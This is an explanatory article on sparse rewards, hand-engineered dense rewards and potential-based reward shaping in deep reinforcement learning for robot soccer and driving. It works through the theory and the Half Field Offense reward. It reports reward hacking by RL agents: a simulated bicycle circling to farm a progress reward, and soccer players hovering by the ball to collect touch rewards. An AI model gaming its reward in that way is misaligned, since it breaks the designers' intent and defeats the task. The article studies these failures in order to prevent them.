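# Sparse rewards and hand-engineered dense rewards in deep reinforcement learning for robot soccer and driving

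## Why a reward for goals alone gives a new learner nothing to learn from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, guided only by a number called the reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network produces the behaviour, and training adjusts that network. Researchers have applied the method to soccer, with simulated and physical robots, and to driving, in simulators and racing games. In both fields, someone has to decide what earns a reward. The obvious choices are scoring a goal and reaching a destination, but an untrained network can rarely learn from either.

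### Agents, episodes and returns

The agent is the program that makes the decisions, and the environment is everything it deals with. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual description of their interaction: the agent observes part of the environment and chooses an action, the action changes the state of the environment, and a reward may follow. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions.

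In an example soccer task, a robot is alone on a pitch with a ball and an empty goal. Ten times a second, it reads the ball's position and its own joint angles, and its policy outputs a command for each motor. An episode runs from the starting position until the robot scores or 20 seconds pass, so it lasts at most 200 steps. A driving agent reads a camera image and its speed, and outputs steering and throttle commands. Its episode ends when it reaches the destination, crashes or runs out of time.

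The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. If r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a goal worth 1 that falls 200 steps ahead adds about 0.13 to the return at kick-off. A five-minute drive has 3,000 steps at the same rate, and an arrival worth 1 shrinks to less than a trillionth. At γ = 0.999 it keeps about 0.05 of its value, so long tasks need a discount factor very close to 1. Training is the search for a policy with the highest expected return.

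A sparse reward is zero at almost every step, such as 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise. A dense reward gives information at most steps, such as how much closer the robot has just moved to the ball. Many tasks can use either. In the usual walking benchmarks for simulated robots, the reward depends on the robot's speed, but *Low-Switching Policy Gradient with Exploration via Online Sensitivity Sampling* (2023) used a sparse version that gives 1 whenever the robot exceeds a set speed and 0 otherwise. A robot that goes from a slow crawl to a slightly faster one gets more reward under the dense version but still gets zero under the sparse one.

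A constant reward other than zero causes the same problem. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) used a reward of −1 at every step until the agent reached its goal. An agent that never reaches the goal always receives −1, and it can learn no more from that than from always receiving zero.

Sparse rewards are easy to write and measure the outcome the designer wants, which makes them the natural choice of true reward. However, as Morere, Francis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistically Complete Exploration*, most of the rewards are identical and give the search for a better policy very little direction.

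### Exploration, credit and noise

Rewarding only goals causes several separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

The most obvious problem is exploration. A new policy is a network with random weights, so its actions are close to random. A robot that moves its joints at random falls over near where it started. It does not walk to the ball or kick it into the goal, so it never receives the reward.

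If the ball does go in, the learner receives a single number at the end of an episode of up to 200 decisions and must work out which of them mattered. This is the credit assignment problem, which goes back to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who observed in 1961 that "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions". Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate it with a small grid in which the first move alone determines whether the agent will reach the reward. The later moves are irrelevant but closer to the reward, so a learner that assigns credit by closeness in time will credit the wrong moves.

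Goal counts are also noisy when goals are rare. Suppose one policy scores in an average of one episode out of 1,000 and a better one scores in two. If each runs for 1,000 episodes, the better policy will score no more often than the worse one in roughly four comparisons out of ten. This comparison remains unreliable until the number of episodes is many times larger than the average number needed to score a goal.

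### What happens in a policy gradient

Most algorithms for training an agent belong to one of two families, or combine them. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. A round of training begins with a batch of N episodes under the current policy, which assigns a probability to each possible action and draws one. For every action taken, the algorithm computes ∇log π(a|s), the change to the network's parameters that would make action a more likely in state s. It multiplies that change by the return that followed, adds up the products over all the steps, and averages over the batch:

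estimated update = (1/N) Σ over episodes Σ over steps ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) · Gₜ

Actions that preceded high returns become more likely. If no episode in the batch contained a goal, every return Gₜ is zero. Every product in the estimated update is then zero, so the update is zero and the network does not change.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small, limited steps, learns from how far each return is above or below the expected one. The −1 convention therefore doesn't help either if every episode runs to the same time limit and collects the same penalties, because every return then equals the average and there are no differences to learn from. *Competitive Experience Replay* (2019) states more generally that such algorithms depend on enough variation in the rewards they encounter.

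Language-model training can have the same problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model to repair real software bugs with a method that compares a group of attempts at the same bug. In nearly every group, all the attempts failed, so there was no difference to learn from. The engineers stopped the training run from wrecking the model, but this did not produce the successful attempts it needed to learn from.

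Even when the policy gradient is computed exactly rather than estimated from samples, it can be too small to use. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) considers a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each, and a policy that gives the useful action a probability below 1/4 in every state. For long chains, the exact gradient is no larger than (1/3)^(H/4), which is below 10⁻⁷¹ when H = 600. An algorithm that stops when the gradient is small would stop at this policy, although its return is roughly H/8 or more below the best possible. This result is specific to policy gradient methods. Other algorithms, which explore systematically, solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length.

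Morere and colleagues explain the same failure geometrically. The expected return, as a function of the network's parameters, forms a surface, and under a sparse reward much of that surface is flat. They plotted it for a two-parameter policy on a sparse version of MountainCar, a standard exercise in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Runs that started where the surface sloped converged, while those that started on the flat part wandered for 1,000 rounds. If the parameters move like a random walk in d dimensions, the chance of ever entering a region of radius r whose centre is at distance R is (r/R)^(d−2). For r/R = 1/2 and only 12 parameters, that is about one in a thousand, and real policies have thousands of parameters or more.

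If every return in a batch is exactly zero, the simple estimate above is also exactly zero, and the parameters do not change. They follow a random walk only if there is some source of noise, such as errors in a learned estimate of the expected return. In either case, the learner reaches the goal only by accident.

Even when rewards do arrive, they are a noisy signal of which actions were good. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a simple chain of states. In each state the agent goes right, which moves it one state along, or left, which ends the episode with a reward of −1. Reaching the far end gives a reward of 0. The policy is one number, the probability π of going right, and learning should always raise it. If an agent with π = 0.5 goes right four times and then left, the update formula applies the final −1 to all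 five moves. The four correct moves contribute −1/π each, or −8 together, and the one mistake contributes 1/(1 − π), or +2. The total is −6, so this episode lowers the probability of the correct action. The average update over many episodes has the right sign, but a learner with few informative episodes has too few to average over.

### What happens in value learning

Value learning trains a network Q(s, a) to predict the return that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent then picks the action with the highest prediction. In Deep Q-Networks (DQN), an algorithm for tasks with a fixed list of actions, training pulls each prediction towards a target:

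y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. A new network outputs values near zero. With r = 0 at every step, the target is just the network's own small initial errors, discounted, and in the ideal case repeated training shrinks these to zero. The network then predicts zero for every action, which is correct because the agent receives no reward, but doesn't rank any action above another. Under the −1 convention, the network instead learns the constant −1/(1 − γ), or −100 at γ = 0.99, which doesn't rank the actions either.

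Motor commands and steering angles vary continuously, so the agent cannot check every action to find the best one. Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG) therefore trains two networks: an actor that chooses the action and a critic that estimates Q. The actor improves by following the slope of Q with respect to the action, so it does not improve where that slope is zero.

*The problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) showed that learning from a sparse reward can fail even in a very easy task. The agent starts at one end of a line, and even the smallest step to the left earns the reward and ends the episode. DDPG with its usual exploration noise learned the task in 94% of runs. When the researchers made one action in ten fully random, which guaranteed regular rewards, about 1% of runs still failed after 100,000 training steps.

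Late discovery of the reward explains much of the failure. In 63% of runs, the noise led to the reward within the first 50 steps, and all of those runs succeeded. The success rate was 96% for runs that found it later and 87% for runs that found no reward in the first 1,600 steps. Even with no reward present, training quickly shifted the actor to an extreme policy, always full left or always full right. In the failed runs, it had settled on full right. The critic had learned that a step to the left earns a reward, but its value estimates were flat around the actor's preferred action, so the actor received no correction. When Matheron and colleagues had an optimal policy collect the data from step 20,000 onwards, the runs that were already stuck did not recover.

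Finding the reward is therefore necessary but sometimes not sufficient. The analysis covers deterministic environments and algorithms such as DDPG and its successor TD3, which update the policy along the critic's slope at a single action. PPO does not use that slope, so it avoids this failure, but it also learns nothing from a batch in which every reward is zero.

### How rare is a lucky goal?

Suppose, purely for illustration, that random play scores once in a million episodes. The chance of at least one goal in 20,000 episodes is

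1 − (1 − 0.000001)^20,000 ≈ 0.02

or about 2%. In the other 98% of cases the agent has practised 20,000 times and its policy has received no useful update. An even chance of one goal takes about 693,000 episodes, and a 95% chance about three million. At 20 seconds each, three million episodes are nearly two years of play, for one goal that then has to teach the agent which of its twitches mattered.

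If scoring a goal takes k correct choices in a row, and each choice has four options with only one right, random play succeeds with probability (1/4)^k. For k = 10, that is about one in a million.

| Correct choices in a row (k) | Chance per episode | Chance of any goal in 20,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 1,024 | practically certain |
| 8 | 1 in 65,536 | 26% |
| 10 | 1 in about 1 million | 1.9% |
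| 12 | 1 in about 17 million | 0.12% |
| 20 | 1 in about 1.1 trillion | about 2 in 100 million |

The task goes from easy to hopeless between five choices and twelve. A faster computer adds only one or two choices to what can be learned, because each additional correct choice takes four times as many episodes. Real soccer is easier than the case in the table, because many different sequences end in a goal and a player can make up for a mistake. This lowers the effective k, but the number of episodes needed still grows exponentially with it.

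Andrychowicz and colleagues measured this kind of abrupt failure in an artificial task. The agent has to turn a string of n bits into a given target string by flipping one bit at a time. Plain DQN solved the task for strings of up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible states. They argue that standard algorithms are bound to fail above 40 bits because they will never experience any reward other than −1.

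Continuous controls usually make it even harder to reach a goal by chance. Suppose a manoeuvre needs every control to be in the right tenth of its range at the same moment. Random commands would achieve this on average once in 100 tries for a car with steering and throttle, and once in 10²⁰ for a humanoid with 20 joints. Real movements tolerate more error than this, but each added joint is still one more thing to get right. Random commands also tend to cancel one another. Random throttle and braking leave a car roughly where it started, and random twitches of the hip and knee do not add up to a step. Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans (2016), in *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards*, therefore say that relying on a bonus that merely keeps actions random is ineffective in high-dimensional spaces with sparse rewards.

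Undirected exploration of this kind can sometimes solve sparse-reward tasks, although a 2022 survey, *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, calls this almost impossible. In the speed-threshold experiments described earlier, PPO found the reward with a simulated one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker, but not with a running robot called the half-cheetah. The walker and the half-cheetah both have six motors, so the number of joints alone does not explain the difference. Much depends on how often a learner's clumsy early behaviour happens to earn the reward. In soccer this happens too rarely, and a player in simulated RoboCup, the best-known robot soccer competition, could not learn from goals alone. Its designers' solution is described later.

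### Remedies other than dense rewards

Exploration bonuses reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, regardless of the task. This gives the agent a second objective, and Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, warn that without careful balance it can draw the agent away from the best policy. Results vary with the design of the bonus. The exploration method from *Low-Switching Policy Gradient with Exploration via Online Sensitivity Sampling* found the reward with all three walking robots, but an older exploration method failed with the walker, even though plain PPO had succeeded with it.

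Hindsight relabelling lets an agent learn from a failed attempt by treating the state it reached as the goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues give the example of a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have scored had the net stood further to the right. Their algorithm stores each episode twice, once with the original goal and once with the reached state as the goal. With relabelling, DQN solved the bit-string task for strings of up to 50 bits. On three tasks with a simulated robot arm (pushing a box, sliding a puck and picking up a box), DDPG solved all three almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) still calls hindsight relabelling the most common form of goal relabelling, and notes that it assumes each goal carries a binary reward and some function gives the goal that any state achieves.

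Relabelling still relies on random exploration to get near the real goal, and *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024) notes that the likelihood of this falls exponentially with distance. This matters in soccer because a robot that never touches the ball can learn from relabelled attempts only how to leave the ball where it is.

A curriculum begins with easy versions of the task, such as a ball on the goal line, and moves on to harder ones. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a similar method for picking up the box. They started half the episodes with the box already in the gripper, because at first they could not train any policy otherwise.

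Demonstrations give the agent successful episodes to imitate before it starts practicing on its own. Morere and colleagues generate them without an expert, using a planning algorithm that grows a tree of reachable states until one branch reaches the goal. The method requires resetting the environment to any earlier state, so it is largely limited to simulators.

Self-play trains an agent against or among copies of itself, so its opponents are never much better than it is. This keeps matches winnable, but two beginners on a large pitch may still go a very long time without a goal.

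Many designers of soccer and driving agents instead write denser rewards by hand. One form, potential-based shaping, is proven to leave the best policies unchanged. Most handwritten rewards have no such proof, and even a sensible-looking one may not help. Andrychowicz and colleagues rewarded their robot arm for bringing the box closer to its target. They tried plain and squared distances, and rewards for progress as well as for closeness. The agent solved no task with any of these rewards, with or without relabelling. In some runs the agent, which lost reward whenever it pushed the box the wrong way, learned not to touch the box.

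## Shaping rewards and when they are safe: early soccer and bicycle learners

A shaping reward is added to the true reward to make learning easier. The robot arm that learned to leave its box alone did so to avoid the penalties in its shaping reward. Two learners from the late 1990s failed in the opposite way, by repeatedly collecting a shaping reward instead of doing the task. This is reward hacking, which means getting high reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

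### A bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then to ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation that the reward function rewarded this circling.

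For example, suppose the agent earns one point for each metre it moves closer to a goal 1,000 metres away and loses none for moving away. A lap of a circle with a radius of 50 metres brings it 100 metres closer and then takes it 100 metres back, which earns 100 points. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points once, so an agent that completes more than ten laps collects more (leaving aside discounting and any reward for arriving).

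### Soccer players that stayed by the ball

The soccer story comes from Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, who reported in 1999 that David Andre and Astro Teller had rewarded their players for touching the ball, and that the players learned to stay beside it and touch it repeatedly. *Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) does not mention this episode, and the scoring system it describes would have made such behavior unlikely.

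Their team, Darwin United, played in the simulated league of RoboCup in 1998. Andre and Teller used genetic programming, not reinforcement learning. This method keeps a population of programs, scores each one, and makes new programs by mutating and recombining the existing ones. The sparse-reward problem is the same, however. In a longer version of the paper, Andre and Teller call scoring even once a "needle in a haystack" search problem. They therefore gave each team a total made up of several scores, where lower is better:

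| What counts | How the score works | Size in the total |
|---|---|---|
| Getting near the ball | Distance at which the player sees the ball, as a fraction of its starting distance | up to 0.001 |
| Kicking the ball | Starts at 0.5, falls to 0 with repeated kicks that send the ball out of kicking range, rises to 1 with missed chances to kick | up to 0.01 |
| Side of the pitch | Near 0 if the ball stays by the opponents' goal, near 1 if it stays by the team's own | up to 0.1 |
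| Being "alive" | A penalty unless the player turns and runs forward at least once | up to 1 |
| Scoring | −1 for each goal | up to 10 |
| Result | 10 for a win, 30 for a draw, 40 for a loss | 10 to 40 |

Andre and Teller chose the scales so that each item would outweigh all the earlier ones combined. Approaching the ball matters while no team can kick, but it has almost no effect once teams score goals. The kicking score requires the ball to roll away, so a player gains nothing from it by tapping the ball without moving it.

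The matches became harder in stages as well. A team first had to score on an empty field within 30 seconds. It then faced "kicking posts", players that stood still and kicked the ball upfield whenever it came close. A team that scored against them played the 1997 champions, from Humboldt University, and if it scored again, it played three games against other successful teams. Teams that failed a stage got the worst possible score for the games they missed.

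At RoboCup-98, Darwin United won one match, drew one and lost one, and finished in the middle of the rankings. This result cannot be attributed to the scoring system alone, because Andre and Teller had also given the first generation simple routines, written in about two hours, for running to the ball and kicking it. They report no comparison with a population scored on goals alone.

Their protection depends on each score being capped for a whole match. A reinforcement learning agent usually collects reward at every step, so a small weight alone does not provide the same protection. A reward of 0.001 per step for being near the ball adds up to 3 over 3,000 steps, more than the reward of 1 for a goal.

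### One loop under three rewards

Ng, Harada and Russell proposed a form of shaping reward that an agent cannot farm. The designer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is the discounted change in that score:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

A small example shows how this differs from the rewards that failed. A cyclist rides around a loop of four points, A, B, C and D, which lie 3, 2, 1 and 2 metres from a goal. Each move takes one step. From C, the cyclist can either continue to D or ride into the goal, which pays a true reward of 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.99. The designer might add one of these shaping rewards:

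- **Progress only:** 1 point for each metre gained and nothing for metres lost. The four moves of a lap from A pay 1, 1, 0 and 0.
- **Nearness:** 3 minus the distance to the goal, paid on arrival at each point. A lap pays 1, 2, 1 and 0.
- **Potential-based:** Φ is also 3 minus the distance, so it is 0 at A, 1 at B, 2 at C and 1 at D. It is 0 at the goal, because the episode ends there. A lap pays 0.99, 0.98, −1.01 and −1.

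With discounting, the potential-based rewards over the lap sum to 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.98 − 0.99² × 1.01 − 0.99³ × 1, which is exactly zero. The table gives the total discounted return from A, including the reward of 10 for the goal.

| Reward | Straight to the goal | Circle forever | Stop at C forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward alone | 9.80 | 0 | 0 |
| With progress only | 12.77 | 50.50 | 1.99 |
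| With nearness | 15.72 | 100.50 | 199.00 |
| With the potential-based form | 9.80 | 0 | 0 |

An agent can keep collecting either the progress reward or the nearness reward by circling. Under the nearness reward, it earns even more by stopping one metre short, much as the soccer players stayed by the ball. Under the potential-based reward, an agent that moves away loses everything it gained on the approach. If it stays at C, it loses 0.02 per step, which eventually cancels the gain from getting there.

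The same form would fix a reward for touching the ball. Suppose the potential is 0.5 while the player is touching the ball and 0 otherwise. Making contact gives a reward of 0.5γ, and breaking contact one step later gives a penalty of 0.5, which is discounted to 0.5γ. The two cancel, so repeated touching adds no net reward.

### Why the best policies do not change

The theorem, as Klassen presents it, is that every policy that is optimal with a potential-based shaping reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The proof takes a few lines. Over an episode of H steps that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_H, the added rewards are worth

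[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term up to the last. The sum telescopes, leaving only its two ends:

shaped return = true return + γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s₀)

If the task never ends and Φ is bounded, the term γ^H Φ(s_H) shrinks to zero as H grows. If the task ends in a final state with potential zero, the term is zero. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount, so the policies' ranking and the gaps between them stay the same. A policy that falls 0.1 short of the best under the shaped reward also falls 0.1 short under the true one.

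Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that the potential-based form is necessary to guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy when the designer doesn't know how the environment works or what the true reward is. For any shaping reward of another form, there is some environment and true reward for which it changes the best policy. *Inverse RL*, a set of lecture notes, likewise states that the form is unique assuming the transitions can be arbitrary.

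A designer who knows the task may be able to use other shaping rewards safely. In the loop above, the progress reward becomes harmless if the goal is worth more than about 48.5, because riding straight there is then worth more than circling. It is also harmless at γ = 0.9 with the original goal reward of 10, when the direct route is worth 10.81 and endless circling only 5.52. On a one-way road with no loops, the agent could not collect extra reward by circling. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the transformations of a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

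### Where the episode ends

Most soccer and driving episodes end with a goal, a crash or a time limit, so the term γ^H Φ(s_H) matters in practice. Suppose the cyclist can also crash at C, which ends the episode, and the designer leaves the potential there at 2. An agent that rides from A to C and crashes on the next step keeps 0.99³ × 2, or about 1.94 points, although its true return is zero. If the goal is hard to reach, crashing beside it may be the best policy under this reward.

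Papers disagree about which tasks the original proof covers. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* (2020) says it covers tasks of finite length. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) says it covers only tasks that never end or that end in a single absorbing state, and extends the treatment to episodes that end at different times and in different states. The telescoped sum supports the more cautious reading. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) writes out the same leftover term and notes that the last state depends on the policy, so maximising the shaped return is no longer the same as maximising the true one.

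The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) also applies this to episodes cut off by a time limit. A robot that is next to the ball when time runs out then loses the shaping reward it received for getting there.

A designer can also easily get the discount factor wrong. *Learning to Run with Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Demonstrations from Video Data* specifies that the γ in the shaping reward must be the one the learner uses. If the designer leaves it out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), each step gives an extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′), a small reward for nearness. In the loop, stopping at C forever would then be worth 1.99 instead of zero. This is harmless if the goal reward is 10, but not if it is 1.

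### Shaping as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that shaping rewards can help even though they cancel out, because they have the same effect as changing the learner's initial values. The paper compares two learners that each keep a table of values Q(s, a). One starts from some initial table and receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping rewards, but starts from the same table with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. If both have the same experiences, they make exactly the same updates.

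The first move in the loop, from A to B, shows this. A shaped learner whose table starts at zero receives a reward of 0.99, so its prediction error is 0.99. An unshaped learner whose table starts at Φ receives no reward, but B has a value of 1 in its table, which is discounted to 0.99, so its error is also 0.99. Wiewiora proves by induction that the errors remain equal throughout learning.

The two learners also behave alike if they choose actions based only on the differences between action values in a state. Φ(s) adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state, so it does not affect the choice. Nearly all common ways of choosing actions meet this condition, including usually taking the highest-valued action and occasionally a random one.

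A potential is therefore a first guess at how good each state is, which experience then corrects. The ideal guess is the value of the state under the best policy. Klassen gives two of the approximations that Ng, Harada and Russell tried. For a grid where a move succeeds 80% of the time and costs 1, they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. For a grid where the agent must collect four numbered flags in order and then reach the goal, they used

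Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5) / 5

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. Each flag raises the potential by t/5. This rewards intermediate stages, as Andre and Teller did, but keeps the guarantee.

### How a potential can slow learning

A wrong guess at the initial values can be worse than no guess. Wiewiora points out that when the values are too low, a learner may need time exponential in the size of the task to find the goal. With optimistic values in a deterministic environment, it needs only polynomial time. The best policy is the same in both cases, but a learner with limited training time may never reach it.

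Müller and Kudenko showed that shaping can be sensitive to the learner's initial values. They trained a table-based learner to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state as the ideal potential. With this potential, the best action in a state has a shaped reward of zero and every other action has a negative one. The agent learned quickly when the table started at 0, but had not converged after 100,000 steps when it started at 1 or −1. At 1, every untried action looks better than those already tried, so the agent has to try them all, possibly several times. At −1, a mediocre action can look good because the agent tried it early.

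Adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state can correct such a mismatch. This changes the reward for each ordinary step by a fixed amount b, and the last step of the episode cancels the accumulated change. The theorem gives the same optimal policies for every value of b. Müller and Kudenko tested this with DQN on MountainCar, where each step earns −1, using the car's speed as the potential. Of the values they tried, only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1, which offsets the −1 per step, gave the best policies. On Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole and earns 1 per step, values of b at or below zero beat learning without shaping, while positive values left performance close to zero.

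The correction can itself mislead the learner. On a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, it produced large positive rewards for ending an episode anywhere, even by running out of time. Some runs then kept returning to a square where an episode had once timed out, while others quickly found the best route.

Discounting can also give a small step forward the wrong sign. When Φ is positive, an improvement of δ earns a negative shaping reward if

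δ < Φ(s) × (1 − γ) / γ

Suppose a designer sets a car's potential to the number of metres it has driven along its route. After 1,000 metres, with γ = 0.99, the car must gain more than 10.1 metres in a single step to get a positive shaping reward. At ten steps a second, that is over 100 metres per second. The total return is still correct, but an inexperienced learner is penalised for driving forward at any normal speed. Müller and Kudenko recommend a potential that grows exponentially, so that the smallest improvement that earns a positive shaping reward no longer depends on how far the agent has come.

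### What shaping does for a policy gradient

Wiewiora's result covers tables of values, but many soccer and driving agents use policy-gradient methods such as PPO. Potential-based shaping changes the return in the basic policy-gradient update from Gₜ to Gₜ − Φ(sₜ), by the telescoping argument. The extra term depends on the state but not on the action, so its contribution to the update averages to zero over the actions the policy might take in that state. This is because raising one action's probability lowers the total probability of the others by the same amount.

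Potential-based shaping therefore cannot help the plain method learn on a flat surface, because the updates from batches without goals change from zero to noise. PPO normally does better because it also trains a critic and uses the critic's predictions in place of some of the later rewards. Early in training, the critic predicts roughly zero everywhere, so a step towards the ball turns out better than predicted and becomes more likely. Once the critic has learned the potentials, its predictions account for the later deduction of the shaping reward and this advantage disappears, so the agent has to find the true reward before then.

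If no later penalty cancels the reward for being near the ball, that reward keeps pushing the agent towards the ball throughout training. This helps when training is limited, but it also lets the agent keep collecting the reward without trying to score.

### How much data shaping can save

The 1999 theorem says nothing about speed. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved that prior knowledge can reduce the experience a learner needs, but they put it into the learning algorithm instead of adding a potential-based reward. Their starting point was UCBVI, an algorithm that explores systematically by adding a bonus for rarely tried actions. They assumed that the designer can supply a rough estimate Ṽ(s) of each state's best achievable value V\*(s), and that the true value is never more than β times the estimate:

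V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

Their algorithm scales the exploration bonus by the estimate Ṽ, so unpromising states get a smaller bonus, and caps the learned value of each state at βṼ(s). If an action leads to a state whose cap is below what the agent can achieve by another route, the algorithm soon stops choosing that action. It therefore also stops visiting states that the agent can reach only through such actions. The main term in the bound on the learner's total shortfall then depends on the number of states that remain, not on the size of the whole environment.

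In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, a good estimate can rule out the half that leads away from the goal. Gupta and colleagues found large savings in such a maze and much smaller ones in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out. Moderate errors in the estimate made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning. These tests used small mazes with a separate table entry for every state, so they do not show how large the savings would be with a neural network in soccer or driving.

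Gupta and colleagues also observe that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping and mostly hand-write rewards that may change which policy is best. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues found flaws in nearly all the published driving rewards they checked.

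## Scoring on an empty goal in simulated RoboCup soccer

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Parameterized Action Space* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) introduced a hand-engineered reward for a simulated soccer player, and other researchers reused the reward for years. The player had to find the ball, take it towards an empty goal and score.

The task is set in Half Field Offense (HFO), a simplified version of RoboCup's two-dimensional simulation league. Full matches are long, their results vary widely, and a program has to handle free kicks and offside. HFO keeps only attacking and defending one goal, and this task had no goalkeeper. The player and the ball started at random positions in the attacking half. An episode ended when the player scored, the ball left the field or 500 steps had passed.

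At each step, the player's network receives 58 numbers, including the player's speed and stamina, whether it can kick, and the angles and distances to the ball and the goal. The player can dash, kick, turn or tackle. A dash or a kick needs a power from 0 to 100 and a direction, while a turn or a tackle needs only a direction. The actor network, trained with DDPG, outputs ten numbers: a score for each of the four actions and the six powers and directions they need. The player carries out the action with the highest score.

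Hausknecht and Stone wrote that the true reward in this domain comes from winning full matches, and that this reward is far too sparse to learn from. Rewarding only goals did not solve the problem, because acting at random is "exceedingly unlikely to yield even a single goal" in a reasonable time. According to the slides for Hausknecht's doctoral thesis, *Cooperation and Communication in Multiagent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hausknecht, 2016), an agent rewarded only for goals never learns to approach the ball. Hausknecht and Stone called it "disappointing that reward engineering is necessary" and hoped that better exploration methods would replace it.

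### The four terms

The reward at each step is

r = Δd(agent, ball) + first-kick bonus + 3·Δd(ball, goal) + 5·goal

where Δd is the distance gained during the step, which is negative if the distance grows. The first term pays the player for approaching the ball. The bonus is 1, and the player receives it the first time in an episode that it is close enough to kick. The third term pays for moving the ball towards the centre of the goal, and scoring pays 5. The terms guide the player through the same stages as Andre and Teller's scores. The player can collect the bonus only once per episode, so it gains nothing by touching the ball repeatedly.

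The third term needs a larger weight because every kick also moves the ball away from the player. If a kick sends the ball 4 units towards the goal and 4 units away from the player, equal weights give a reward of 4 − 4 = 0. A weight of 3 on the third term gives a reward of 12 − 4 = 8.

With equal weights, an imperfect kick would lose reward. If the goal is far away and the ball travels a distance L at an angle θ from the direction of the goal, it gets about L·cos θ closer to the goal and L further from the player. The sum is L(cos θ − 1), which is zero for a perfectly aimed kick and negative for any other. The player could recover the loss by running after the ball, but a new critic has not yet learned to predict this. With a weight of 3 on the ball's progress toward the goal, the sum is L(3 cos θ − 1), which is positive for any kick within about 70 degrees of the goal. An untrained player's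 rough kicks can therefore earn reward immediately.

The right weight depends on the units. The gym-soccer software package offers the same task, but a copy of its code on uithub multiplies the ball-to-goal term by 0.6 instead of 3. The code also measures the approach to the ball as a change in "proximity" rather than distance, so the two weights are not directly comparable. Ecosyste.ms' *gym-soccer* page describes a second version of the task, which gives a reward of 1 for a goal and 0 otherwise, as very difficult.

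### How close the reward is to potential-based shaping

The two distance terms are nearly potential-based. Let the potential be

Φ = −d(agent, ball) − 3·d(ball, goal)

which rises towards zero as the player brings the ball to the goal. At each step, the distance terms add up to Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Without discounting, they telescope, so a player that dribbles in a circle gains nothing, unlike Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle.

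The 2015 paper does not give its discount factor. *On-Policy vs. Off-Policy Updates for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2016) used γ = 0.99 for the same task and reward. The reward omits γ from the shaping formula, which adds the extra (1 − γ)Φ(s′) per step mentioned earlier. Because Φ is negative here, with γ = 0.99 this term is a penalty of 1% of the remaining weighted distance at each step.

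The omission does not let the player farm the reward. If the potentials during an episode of H steps are Φ₀, Φ₁, …, Φ_H, the discounted total of the distance terms is

(1 − γ)(Φ₁ + γΦ₂ + … + γ^(H−2) Φ_(H−1)) + γ^(H−1) Φ_H − Φ₀

The weights on Φ₁ to Φ_H add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of the later potentials minus the first one. An average cannot exceed its largest value, so the distance terms never contribute more reward than the improvement from the player's starting position to the best position it reached, however long it moves.

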